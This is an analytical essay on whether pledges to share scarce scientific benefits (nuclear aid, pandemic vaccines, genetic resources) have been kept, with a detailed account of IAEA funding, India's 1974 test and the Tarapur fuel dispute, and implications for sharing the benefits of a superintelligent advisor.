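# Are pledges to share scarce scientific benefits kept? The nuclear, pandemic and genetic-resource record, and what it implies for a superintelligent advisor

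## What is promised when scarce science is to be shared?

A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise by those who hold a scarce resource or technology to give others part of what it yields. Governments and companies have made such pledges about nuclear materials, vaccines and the genes of wild plants and microbes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, reports that the UN's AI Advisory Body and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for similar sharing of the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

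The holder is the state, company or group that controls the resource and decides whether to share it. The recipient is the state or population to which the holder promised the benefit. Pressure is a situation where keeping the promise would harm the holder's interests, such as a shortage at home, a security scare or a contest with a rival.

International law gives some support to the idea that outsiders have a claim on other people's discoveries. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue further that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI if it proves as transformative as many expect. They begin with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century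 London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and children died in births that forceps could have eased. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt, and in 1959 the company let every other carmaker use the design without royalties.

A holder who pledges to share a scarce resource keeps control of it and promises others a part. This falls between the Chamberlens, who kept their obstetric forceps secret, and Volvo, which let other carmakers use its seat-belt patent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue about what holders owe, and they treat how the benefits would reach everyone as an empirical question that needs separate work. Past pledges offer some evidence on that question, because we can compare what holders promised with what they later did.

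### Four bargains

The oldest of the four began on 8 December 1953, when US President Eisenhower, in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allot it to farming, medicine and, above all, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Governments would contribute "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", and Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He did not say whether anyone other than the contributors would judge what prudence permitted.

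The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) requires the agency (IAEA) to spread the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help does not further any military purpose. A government that receives technical assistance from the IAEA agrees in writing to use it only for peaceful purposes.

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* widened the exchange. States without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In Article IV, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and those in a position to help agree to do so, with due consideration for the developing world. The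 article specifies no quantity, date or supplier. Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions (for digging canals, say), comes closest to setting a price, requiring that the charge be as low as possible and exclude research costs. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out the American reading, under which a state has a right to any of these benefits only while it meets its non-proliferation obligations.

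The influenza bargain differs in that the countries promised benefits supply something the companies need. A company must know a new flu strain to make a vaccine against it, and the first samples may come from a country that makes no vaccine. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, countries send such samples to laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO), and the companies that receive them promise products in return. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* records that the World Health Assembly adopted the Framework unanimously on 24 May 2011, and that it came into effect that day. Its stated objective places virus sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing". According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, both apply only to H5N1 bird flu and other influenza viruses with pandemic potential, which excludes seasonal flu and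 every other pathogen.

The Framework itself is not legally binding. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), in the negotiators' text of April 2011, says that member states "should" provide samples, and a footnote mentions a proposal to call the document "Guidelines" instead. The negotiators knew that vaccine would be scarce in a pandemic, since the same text expresses "serious concern" that the world could not make enough.

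What does bind is a contract, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2). WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes it as a legally binding agreement between WHO and a manufacturer, research institution or other body that receives the viruses. In the model text from WHO, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these options:

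- donate at least 10% of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO;
- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it royalty-free, to those manufacturers or to WHO.

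"Real-time" means that WHO takes its percentage as the doses leave the factory, without waiting for the holder to meet its own needs. A footnote lets the negotiators set the percentage anywhere between 5% and 20%. Disputes that the parties cannot resolve go to binding arbitration. However, the model leaves several clauses for WHO and each company to fill in, including the force majeure clause, which determines which events excuse a party from performing.

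For genetic resources, the holder is the company or institute that uses a plant or microbe, and the recipient is the country that provided it. The country may control access to what grows on its territory, but the pledge concerns what the user later makes of it. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol* (2010), a user needs the providing country's prior informed consent before researching the material's genetic or biochemical make-up, unless that country decides otherwise. The user then shares the benefits of that research, and of any product that follows, with the country in a "fair and equitable way" on "mutually agreed terms". These benefits may be royalties, but a factsheet from the Convention also lists research results and technology transfer.

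The protocol requires the states that have joined it to take "legislative, administrative or policy measures, as appropriate". It doesn't set a percentage to be shared. The provider and user agree on one themselves, so a small royalty and a large one can both comply.

For COVID-19 vaccines, most recipients had nothing comparable to trade. Gavi, a Swiss-based vaccine foundation, administered the COVAX Facility, which pooled money and demand from many countries to buy vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Richer participants paid for themselves, while donors paid for poorer ones. Gavi's *Terms and Conditions for Self-Financing Participants* states the principle of solidarity as "Everybody contributes so that everyone can benefit."

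The terms specify exact payments. A country that chose the committed option could order doses for between 10% and 50% of its population, paying $1.60 a dose upfront and guaranteeing a further $8.95 a dose. For example, a hypothetical country of 10 million people that wanted two doses each for a fifth of its population would order 4 million doses, pay $6.4 million upfront and guarantee another $35.8 million. In return, Gavi "will endeavour to procure" the doses "at the earliest possible opportunity, subject to availability".

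Elsewhere in the same document, Gavi uses bolder wording for its goals, which are at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and guaranteed access for every participating economy. Gavi could not have promised much more in the contract itself, because it depended on manufacturers to make the vaccines, and the governments of the countries where they operated could stop shipments at the border. In the terms, Gavi wrote only that participants "should" avoid interfering with vaccine shipments "where possible under national laws".

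| Bargain | Who promises what to whom | In return for | Instrument and year | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear help | States with nuclear technology promise materials, equipment and know-how to states without nuclear weapons | Peaceful use, inspection and no nuclear weapons | IAEA Statute (1956); NPT, Article IV (1968) | Treaty law, with no amounts or dates for the help |
| Influenza products | Companies promise WHO vaccines, antivirals, other products or licences, for use where the need is greatest | Virus samples | PIP Framework (2011) and its SMTA2 contracts | Framework not binding; each signed contract binding |
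| Proceeds of genetic resources | Users promise money or knowledge to the country of origin | Access to the resource | Nagoya Protocol (2010) | Treaty law for its parties; each contract fixes the share |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Gavi promises participating countries that it will try to obtain doses | Money and solidarity; no resource | COVAX terms (2020) | Payments binding; doses subject to availability |

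These texts generally define recipients' duties more precisely than holders' duties. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons must open talks on its inspection agreement by a set date and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of starting them, while suppliers face no deadline. COVAX participants owed fixed sums for doses that Gavi promised only to try to find. The influenza contract is an exception, because the holder commits to a specific figure. Vague duties are harder to break than exact ones, so a holder can comply with the letter of some of these pledges and still deliver very little.

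### Credible commitment and leverage

Suppose a farmer with a deep well tells his neighbours, in a wet spring, that they may draw from it in any drought. He gives up nothing that day by promising this, and he may well mean it. But in a dry August his own cattle need the water too, and they go without every bucket he gives away. He then has a reason to break his promise just when his neighbours need him to keep it.

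A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the holder will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. The farmer may need his neighbours' help at harvest, or the only road to his farm may cross their land. Leverage is what recipients can withhold or impose if the holder breaks its promise. Roughly, the holder has to lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

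A pandemic closely resembles the drought, because the outbreak that makes the promised vaccines due also makes the holder's own citizens want the same doses. Nuclear pledges become harder to keep for other reasons, for instance when a supplier begins to suspect that a recipient wants a bomb. With genetic resources, the difficulty may grow slowly, as a product starts to earn money and the company selling it sees less reason to give up a share.

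The countries promised a share also vary in their leverage. A country that supplies virus samples can stop sending them, at some risk to its own people. A country rich in species can refuse the next request for access. A party to the NPT can threaten to leave. Article X permits withdrawal on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though suppliers can use this clause too. A country that had already sent its down payment to COVAX had little left to withhold.

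### A superintelligent advisor

A superintelligent advisor is a hypothetical AI that only answers questions, and does so far better than the best human experts. People might ask it how to treat a cancer, design a reactor or negotiate a border, but it would not run the hospital or sign the treaty. Systems that act on their own raise other problems.

Even without generous motives, the holder of a superintelligent advisor would have reasons to promise others a share of its benefits before anyone could compel it to. One reason is to win the consent of governments that fear a rival's monopoly and may try to obstruct it. Clare and colleagues note that sharing could calm a race by reducing what a state expects to lose if it comes second. They add that leading states might offer access on condition that others adopt common safety standards. There is precedent for such incentives. In *Governing dual-use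 technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements on technologies with both civil and military uses, and found that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart both offer members help with peaceful applications as a reason to take part.

Another reason to share is to obtain restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a plan to pool resources so that countries benefit from AI advances without paying for fully independent programmes. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which a state gives up one use of a technology and expects help with the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared AI resources as a way to draw in states behind the frontier, and reports a suggestion that leading states may also favour sharing if it enlarges their share of the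 world market. The holder may also want data, since an advisor on epidemics would probably give better answers if it had other countries' hospital records.

Clare and colleagues distinguish three things a holder could share: access to AI systems, the resources needed to build and run them, and the financial proceeds. Access to an advisor would mean the right to ask it questions. A recipient with only that right depends on the holder every day, and Clare and colleagues warn that a leading state may use such dependence to influence the recipient.

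*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have reason to sign. A guaranteed 20% of future power and resources equals, on average, a 20% chance of all of it, but a state that fears ending up with nothing will prefer the guarantee. Once one side knows it has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The paper describes the two states as able to bind themselves "in principle at least", but the difficulty is holding the winner to the deal afterwards.

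No one can observe that winner, but the holders of nuclear technology, vaccines and profitable genetic products have faced smaller versions of the same choice, and in 2026 so did those who control access to the leading AI models. How much of what they promised did they deliver, how late and in what condition? What did they do when sharing went against their interests? How well does their conduct predict that of whoever controls a superintelligent advisor?

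## Did Atoms for Peace deliver the help it offered?

### The international store

In December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a store of fissile material to supply countries that wanted nuclear energy and to keep the nuclear powers from using the material they contributed in weapons. According to the US Department of Energy's chronology *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that all nuclear nations hand over weapons-grade uranium.

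The IAEA's Statute kept the store of fissile material, but Article IX lets members provide only as much as they "deem advisable". Article III also authorises the agency to act, on request, as an intermediary when one member supplies another, according to the treaty text held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1958).

In 1957, when the IAEA began work, the United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and said it would match what others contributed until July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The agency never built a stockpile from these offers because hardly anyone asked for the material. Japan made the first request, for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada supplied it. Most other early requests were also for research reactors, which need only a few kilograms of uranium-235 each.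 In the 1970s, the agency acted only as an intermediary in contracts for fuel for two power reactors, at Krško in Yugoslavia and Laguna Verde in Mexico.

The United States did not wait for the agency and signed its first bilateral agreement on nuclear cooperation, with Turkey, in 1955. In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for sale or lease to other countries, four times what his government offered the IAEA a year later. A typical early agreement lent the recipient up to six kilograms for a research reactor, and the United States would also pay up to $350,000 towards building one.

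One clause of the IAEA's Statute helps to explain why suppliers preferred bilateral deals. Article IX.J, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), lets the agency's Board of Governors decide how contributed materials are used. A government that contributes materials may not "designate the specific project in which they must be used", so its uranium could go to a country it distrusts. In a bilateral deal, the supplier chose the customer, wrote the inspection terms and could expect some political credit for its generosity.

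Recipients had little reason to insist on the agency's uranium either. The IAEA had no inspection system of its own until 1961 and no money to match the American reactor grants. Prospectors had meanwhile found far more uranium than governments expected in 1953, so a country could get fuel without an international store. (The agency did acquire a small emergency reserve of reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan, but only in 2019.)

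Dozens of countries got research reactors under Atoms for Peace, but they got them from particular suppliers, who could refuse. The part of the plan that would have stopped suppliers from choosing the recipients failed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IV of the 1968 treaty turned the offer of help into a legal duty, though a loose one. Its first paragraph protects an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. The second obliges all parties to facilitate exchange and gives them "the right to participate in" it. Recipients rely heavily on this wording. At the IAEA in November 2025, Egypt's ambassador called technical cooperation a legal obligation and warned that the gap between developing countries' needs and the money available was widening, the Cairo newspaper Al-Shorouk reported. But the treaty gives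 no body the power to decide how much exchange is enough, so a donor can accept the duty and still decide how much to give.

Article V is easier to judge because it names a specific benefit. Each party undertakes to ensure that "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions will be made available" to states without nuclear weapons. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig harbours and canals or to free natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 tests for these purposes between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred between 1965 and 1988. No state without nuclear weapons ever received a nuclear explosion under Article V.

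The nuclear powers did not exactly hoard a valuable service. American tests of peaceful nuclear explosions led to no commercial project, partly because of radioactive contamination, and nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful device from a bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, prohibits all nuclear explosions. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret its Article V, on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions, in light of that ban. A holder may therefore promise to share something that turns out to be worth little, and recipients who gave up the right to develop it themselves will have received nothing for that part of the bargain.

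### How a country gets technical cooperation

Since the store came to so little, the IAEA has mainly kept its side of the bargain through technical cooperation, which consists of training, visits by experts and equipment. The programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, the IAEA reported, mostly in health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture. A project normally goes through these steps:

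1. The country agrees with the agency on a Country Programme Framework, a medium-term plan that ties nuclear techniques to national priorities.
2. The country's National Liaison Officer submits project ideas for a two-year cycle. Under the agency's rules the requesting government defines the nature and extent of the help, a principle that G-77 (2025), the UN coalition of developing countries, asked the agency to write into future programmes.
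3. IAEA staff screen the proposal and work it up with the country into a plan with a budget.
4. A committee of the Board of Governors, the Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee, considers the whole programme and recommends it to the Board, which approves it.
5. The agency buys the equipment, recruits the experts and places the trainees. The recipient pays a participation charge, normally 5% of the cost of its national programme.

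Approval doesn't guarantee that the agency can pay for the project. Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which contributions are voluntary. Member states negotiate a target for the fund, and the agency calculates each state's share using a scale based on contributions to the UN's budget. A state can pledge all, some or none of its share, and may pay late or not at all.

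When the agency approves work but has no money for it, it marks the work with a footnote, "a/", in the programme documents. This may be a whole project or one component, so a country could have funds to train radiographers but not to buy the scanner they would use. The work waits until a donor offers extra money, the recipient pays for it through "government cost-sharing", or the agency finds savings elsewhere.

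The G-77 put this unfunded work at €69.3 million for 2026 and €57.1 million for 2027. The fund's target for 2026 is €98 million, and the agency planned on receiving 94% of it.

### What the payment rate measures

The IAEA calls payments divided by the target the "rate of attainment". If we treat the target as a promise, this rate is a delivery ratio, the amount delivered by a stated date divided by the amount promised for that date. Donors do well by this measure. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) lists rates between 92.4% and 98.7% for every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024 members paid €91.2 million, which was 95.0% of the €96 million target and almost 99% of what they had pledged.

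In 2024, 111 states paid their full share or more, 16 paid part, and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 had tiny shares, some under €1,000, so their failure to pay barely lowered the rate. Spain was an exception. Its share was €1.97 million, and it pledged €470,000 but paid nothing that year. Cameroon, by contrast, paid more than five times its share of €11,520.

The rate rose to 99.6% for 2025, according to G-77 (2026). In November 2025 the same coalition had complained that the year's rate was low compared with earlier years, so a large contributor probably paid in the last weeks. The annual rate counts late and early payments equally, but an agency that has to order equipment can't use them the same way.

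The United States' conduct matters most because it is due to pay a quarter of the fund's target. The United States and China, the second largest contributor, each paid 98.6% of their shares in 2024. The fund reached 99.6% in 2025, so any American cut that year must have been small. That rate doesn't cover gifts outside the fund, and the G-77 noted with concern that both these gifts and the programme's total new resources declined in 2025.

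A high payment rate is weak evidence that the fund meets the need, because the states that pay into it help set the target. They can limit the target to what they are willing to give and then pay nearly all of it. If the fund receives the planned 94% of its €98 million target for 2026, it will have about €92 million. That would cover only 55% of the total once the €69.3 million of unfunded work is included. Gifts from outside the fund, which came to €34.1 million in 2024, will pay for some of the rest. But donors choose where those gifts go, and the G-77 objects that the programme cannot rely on them.

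Even the 55% somewhat overstates the donors' record, since it counts only the work that governments requested and the Board approved. It leaves out any hospital that never applied because its ministry expected to be refused. The target also rose by only about 14% between 2016 and 2024, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter.

The programme's funding is small compared with the cost of bringing electricity to the "power-starved areas" of Eisenhower's speech. Its resources in 2024, including gifts, totalled €135.4 million, or about €900,000 for each country or territory it supported. That amount can train doctors or equip a laboratory, but a nuclear power station costs billions.

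Donors argue that how the money is spent matters as well as how high the target is. In a statement to the Board, *Agenda item 3* (2026), the EU put the contributions of its member states and the European Commission at more than €26 million in 2025 and urged the agency to prioritise among its projects. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, told the same meeting in its own *Agenda item 3* (2026) that the money should go primarily to the countries with the greatest development needs. This is a fair objection to measuring delivery by the total, because a programme could meet its target every year and still spend too much on countries that could pay for themselves.

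According to the G-77's summary, the agency's internal oversight office also found that national and regional projects run systematically behind schedule, mainly because of slow procurement, and that some pilot projects succeed but never spread.

### American audits and Iran's projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance programme in 1997 and again in 2009. In the first audit, the GAO reported that the IAEA had spent about $800 million on technical assistance from 1958 to 1996. Both times, the GAO found that the IAEA lacked good ways to show what its projects achieved.

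In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also examined whether the help could assist a weapons programme. The US Department of Energy had reviewed 1,565 project proposals from 1998 to 2006, often from little more than a title, and flagged 43 as having some potential for proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons). The IAEA approved 34 of those. The GAO also found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million in assistance between 1997 and 2007. Fewer than 3% of the proposals were flagged, and a flag isn't evidence that anyone misused the help. But these findings show why a holder might hesitate to share, because the rules that protect a recipient from political discrimination also stop a donor from excluding a government it suspects.

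Iran is the main case of the UN Security Council overriding those rules. In November 2006 the IAEA's Board declined to approve Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. A month later the Security Council adopted resolution 1737, which restricted the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with a narrow exception for work on light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons. The agency then reviewed the 55 projects that involved Iran, and in March 2007 the Board agreed to suspend 22 of them, wholly or in part.

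In this case, recipients lost two-fifths of the projects once the holders feared a bomb, but the cut followed a published rule and largely spared medicine and farming. A collective body also made the decision, whereas the supplier in a bilateral deal can stop shipments when it likes. That gives a recipient some protection, though not much if it has few allies on the Security Council.

The dispute has returned. The Council's restrictions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but on 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure to restore them, which took effect a month later. Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid. Iran's delegate accused the agency of using expired resolutions to obstruct cooperation, in a statement to the technical cooperation committee published in 2026 by IRIB News, Iran's state broadcaster. He said that the agency had turned down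 some Iranian experts for regional projects and left equipment undelivered, and that reference materials that normally arrive within a week had been on hold for months. These are Iran's own claims, but a payment rate would not show restrictions of this kind.

The agency has its own reasons for caution. In a June 2026 statement, its director general treated the Security Council's resolutions as still in force (IAEA, 2026). He told the Board that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium since military attacks struck the country's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran regards access to cooperation as a right of membership, but suppliers have a strong reason to withhold it while the uranium is unaccounted for.

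### Does civil help spread the bomb?

If civilian nuclear help seldom leads to weapons, countries that have the technology have less excuse for restricting it. Political scientists who have tried to measure this risk disagree.

Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 study examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, after accounting for differences such as industrial capacity and conflict with neighbours. The link was stronger for countries that faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil help trains people and supplies materials that a weapons programme can use, which makes it easier for a government that later feels threatened to attempt a bomb.

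In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out. Using data on its projects since 1972, they found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. This finding applies to only part of the programme, since help with cancer treatment or crop breeding gives a government little it could use in a bomb.

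Both results are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help first, so the help may result from that ambition rather than cause it. Researchers can try to adjust for this, but so few states have pursued nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change an estimate. The type of help also matters. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that sensitive assistance, such as a uranium enrichment plant, made states more likely to acquire weapons, and that ordinary civil cooperation did not.

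Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which had foreign help and an interest in the bomb but never built one. Contact with foreign laboratories gave Yugoslav scientists other careers to pursue, at home or abroad, and a weapons programme depends on keeping its best people. One case is not enough to tell how common this is, but it weakens the assumption that more help always means more capacity to build weapons.

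Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is probably the most useful reply for judging the bargain. He accepts that an energy programme gives a state more of the skills it would need for a bomb. But he argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions if suppliers cut off its fuel and equipment. He finds that states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely historically to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

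Miller attributes these restraints largely to governments that had worried about proliferation since the start of the nuclear age and acted on that worry. If he is right, civil nuclear help was fairly safe partly because suppliers attached conditions to it and could withdraw it. That supports sharing under inspection more than refusing to share. It also implies that the same help would have been less safe as an unconditional right. Suppliers tightened their conditions considerably after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

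## What did nuclear suppliers do after India's 1974 test?

### A reactor for peaceful purposes

The plutonium that India exploded in May 1974 came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied as foreign aid. Under the April 1956 agreement, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor, India provided the site and local labour, and both governments agreed that the reactor would serve only peaceful purposes. It cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*. The United States supplied the heavy water that let the reactor run on natural uranium, and India made a similar promise about the water's use.

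The 1956 agreement with Canada didn't provide for inspection. Canada tried to add some in February 1960, in a secret letter about fuel for the reactor. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), an American official's note of a conversation with a Canadian diplomat, records the letter's terms. India would keep its own records and audit itself once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium made from Canadian fuel, which, according to the letter, nobody could distinguish from plutonium made from Indian fuel. The American replied that Canada in effect had no safeguards. The diplomat said that India might otherwise have finished the reactor alone, and that Canada's prestige would have suffered if the reactor then failed.

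Neither the United States nor Canada had settled in 1956 whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. In late 1970, the United States told India that it would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a similar warning from Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau. Indian officials openly disagreed, because both superpowers were testing nuclear explosions for civil engineering and Article V of the NPT, which India had not signed, treated these as peaceful.

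### Canada stops helping

India exploded its device underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That day David Schneider, of the US embassy in New Delhi, sent a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), about whether India had kept its word. He wrote that the United States had a problem with the Indian government if the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. But he found no deceit in India's earlier public statements, which had admitted that it was studying such explosions.

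The American government reacted mildly at first. The month after the test, a consortium of aid donors pledged India $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before, because high oil prices had hurt the country's economy, according to *Ploughshares and Swords*, Sarkar's 2022 history of India's nuclear programme.

Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation with India. This mainly affected the Rajasthan Atomic Power Station, where Canada was helping India build two power reactors. The governments began talks in March 1975 and initialled an agreement a year later, but Canada ended the cooperation permanently in May 1976. Sarkar reports that India's foreign secretary called this a "breach of faith" because India had been willing to accept stronger safeguards at Rajasthan than its existing agreement required. The foreign secretary blamed Canadian party politics and the press. Besides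 the test, Canadian newspapers criticised Prime Minister Indira Gandhi for suspending civil liberties.

India found another supplier within weeks. In June 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell it 200 tons of heavy water, and the first of it arrived in December. The Soviet government asked for IAEA inspection and a written promise not to use the resulting material in any nuclear explosive, so India got the water on stricter terms than Canada had obtained for CIRUS.

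### New rules for other customers

Seven supplier countries met in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because the group was outside the NPT, it could include France, a major exporter that had not signed the treaty. Under the group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, suppliers should export listed items only under IAEA safeguards and only if the recipient promises not to use them in any nuclear explosive. Suppliers should also show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel (chemically separate its plutonium), since both kinds of plant can make material for bombs.

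The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own laws. In April 1977 Canada proposed making them binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall", according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023). It also wanted customers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear material, including any they produced themselves. The group did not adopt that condition until 1992.

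Canada had already adopted this requirement alone, in December 1976. Its foreign minister told parliament that Canada would sign future contracts with states without nuclear weapons only if they had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. He regretted that other suppliers had not agreed to do the same, and said that Canada would bear the commercial cost of going first. His statement is reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977).

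That rule covered new contracts, but Canada also demanded tighter safeguards from existing customers. In early 1977 it stopped uranium deliveries to the European Economic Community and Japan until they agreed. West Germany was in difficulties by February, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*. Deliveries resumed after about a year. Europe had to amend a 1959 agreement to fit what the exchange of letters, published on EUR-Lex, calls the new Canadian safeguards policy.

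West Germany, Italy and Japan had never tested a nuclear device, and all three had ratified the NPT by the middle of 1976, partly because the United States and Canada had threatened to withhold nuclear supplies from countries outside the treaty. Canada still imposed an embargo on them a few months later.

Canada limited uranium exports to protect its own supply as well as out of concern about weapons. In September 1974, after the oil crisis had made uranium more valuable, it gave priority to domestic needs and restricted export contracts to ten years, according to *Changing scene for uranium in Canada*. Customers would therefore have faced tighter export terms even if India had never tested.

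### Tarapur

India had a much firmer promise of fuel for Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American-built reactors. In a 1963 agreement, the United States guaranteed to supply the enriched uranium the reactors needed until 1993. India agreed to use no other fuel in them, to accept safeguards at the station, and to get American approval before reprocessing the spent fuel.

In March 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It made no lasting exception for countries that already had a fuel agreement. An export now went through these steps:

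1. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent US agency, judged whether the export met the Act's conditions.
2. If the NRC could not find that it did, it referred the application to the President. He could authorise the export if he decided that refusing would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or endanger American security.
3. Congress could still stop the shipment, but only if both chambers voted against it.

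After a grace period, full-scope safeguards became one of the conditions for a licence. The requirement applied to applications received after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first shipment would occur on or after 10 March 1980. The House committee that worked on the bill said it would affect India and South Africa most.

India refused full-scope safeguards, but the United States still approved the first shipment under the Act. The NRC referred it to President Carter in April 1978, he authorised it within days, and the House voted 227 to 181 against overturning his decision.

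The larger dispute came in 1980, over two applications that India's agent had filed in September 1978 and August 1979 for a total of 39,718 kilograms of fuel. The State Department argued that both fell within the grace period, because the applicant had planned to make the first shipments before March 1980. In *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, Bickwit (1980), the NRC's top lawyer, called this position "not defensible". He pointed out that, by the same logic, an application from 1975 could escape the new condition indefinitely if officials delayed their decision. In May, the NRC voted unanimously against the licences.

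Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported strongly negative reactions to the planned export, and Carter wrote on his copy of Brzezinski's memorandum (1980) that he was "concerned about the wisdom of the earlier decision". He nevertheless authorised both shipments on 19 June.

In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, a message to Congress, Carter (1980) gives several reasons for continuing to supply fuel. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and he wanted better relations with India. He also feared that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and that it was free to reprocess the fuel they had already sent.

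India had leverage because the spent fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium, and successive Indian governments had said that their obligations depended on continued American supply. But in 1979 two NRC commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, had argued against another shipment, partly because India would not promise to keep the protections on past exports if the agreement collapsed.

The House voted 298 to 98 on 18 September to block the fuel. Six days later the Senate allowed the shipment by 48 to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. If two senators had changed sides, both chambers would have voted against the shipment and stopped it. By then, India's older application had been waiting for two years.

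The vote only postponed the question of who would supply Tarapur with fuel up to 1993. India still refused full-scope safeguards, and the Reagan administration wanted to end the 1963 agreement. In July 1982 Reagan and Gandhi announced that France would take over the supply. France had no law like the American one and was not bound by the NPT. India signed the fuel agreement with France that November and promised to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes.

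Sarkar argues that the deal also depended on an unwritten understanding that India would not test again. India had been digging test shafts in Rajasthan since early 1981, and she thinks it used them partly as a bargaining chip. An American official asked India's foreign secretary about them during the Tarapur talks, and Gandhi then told a reporter that no test was likely. The timing fits her argument, but Sarkar acknowledges that the understanding is hard to trace in the documents.

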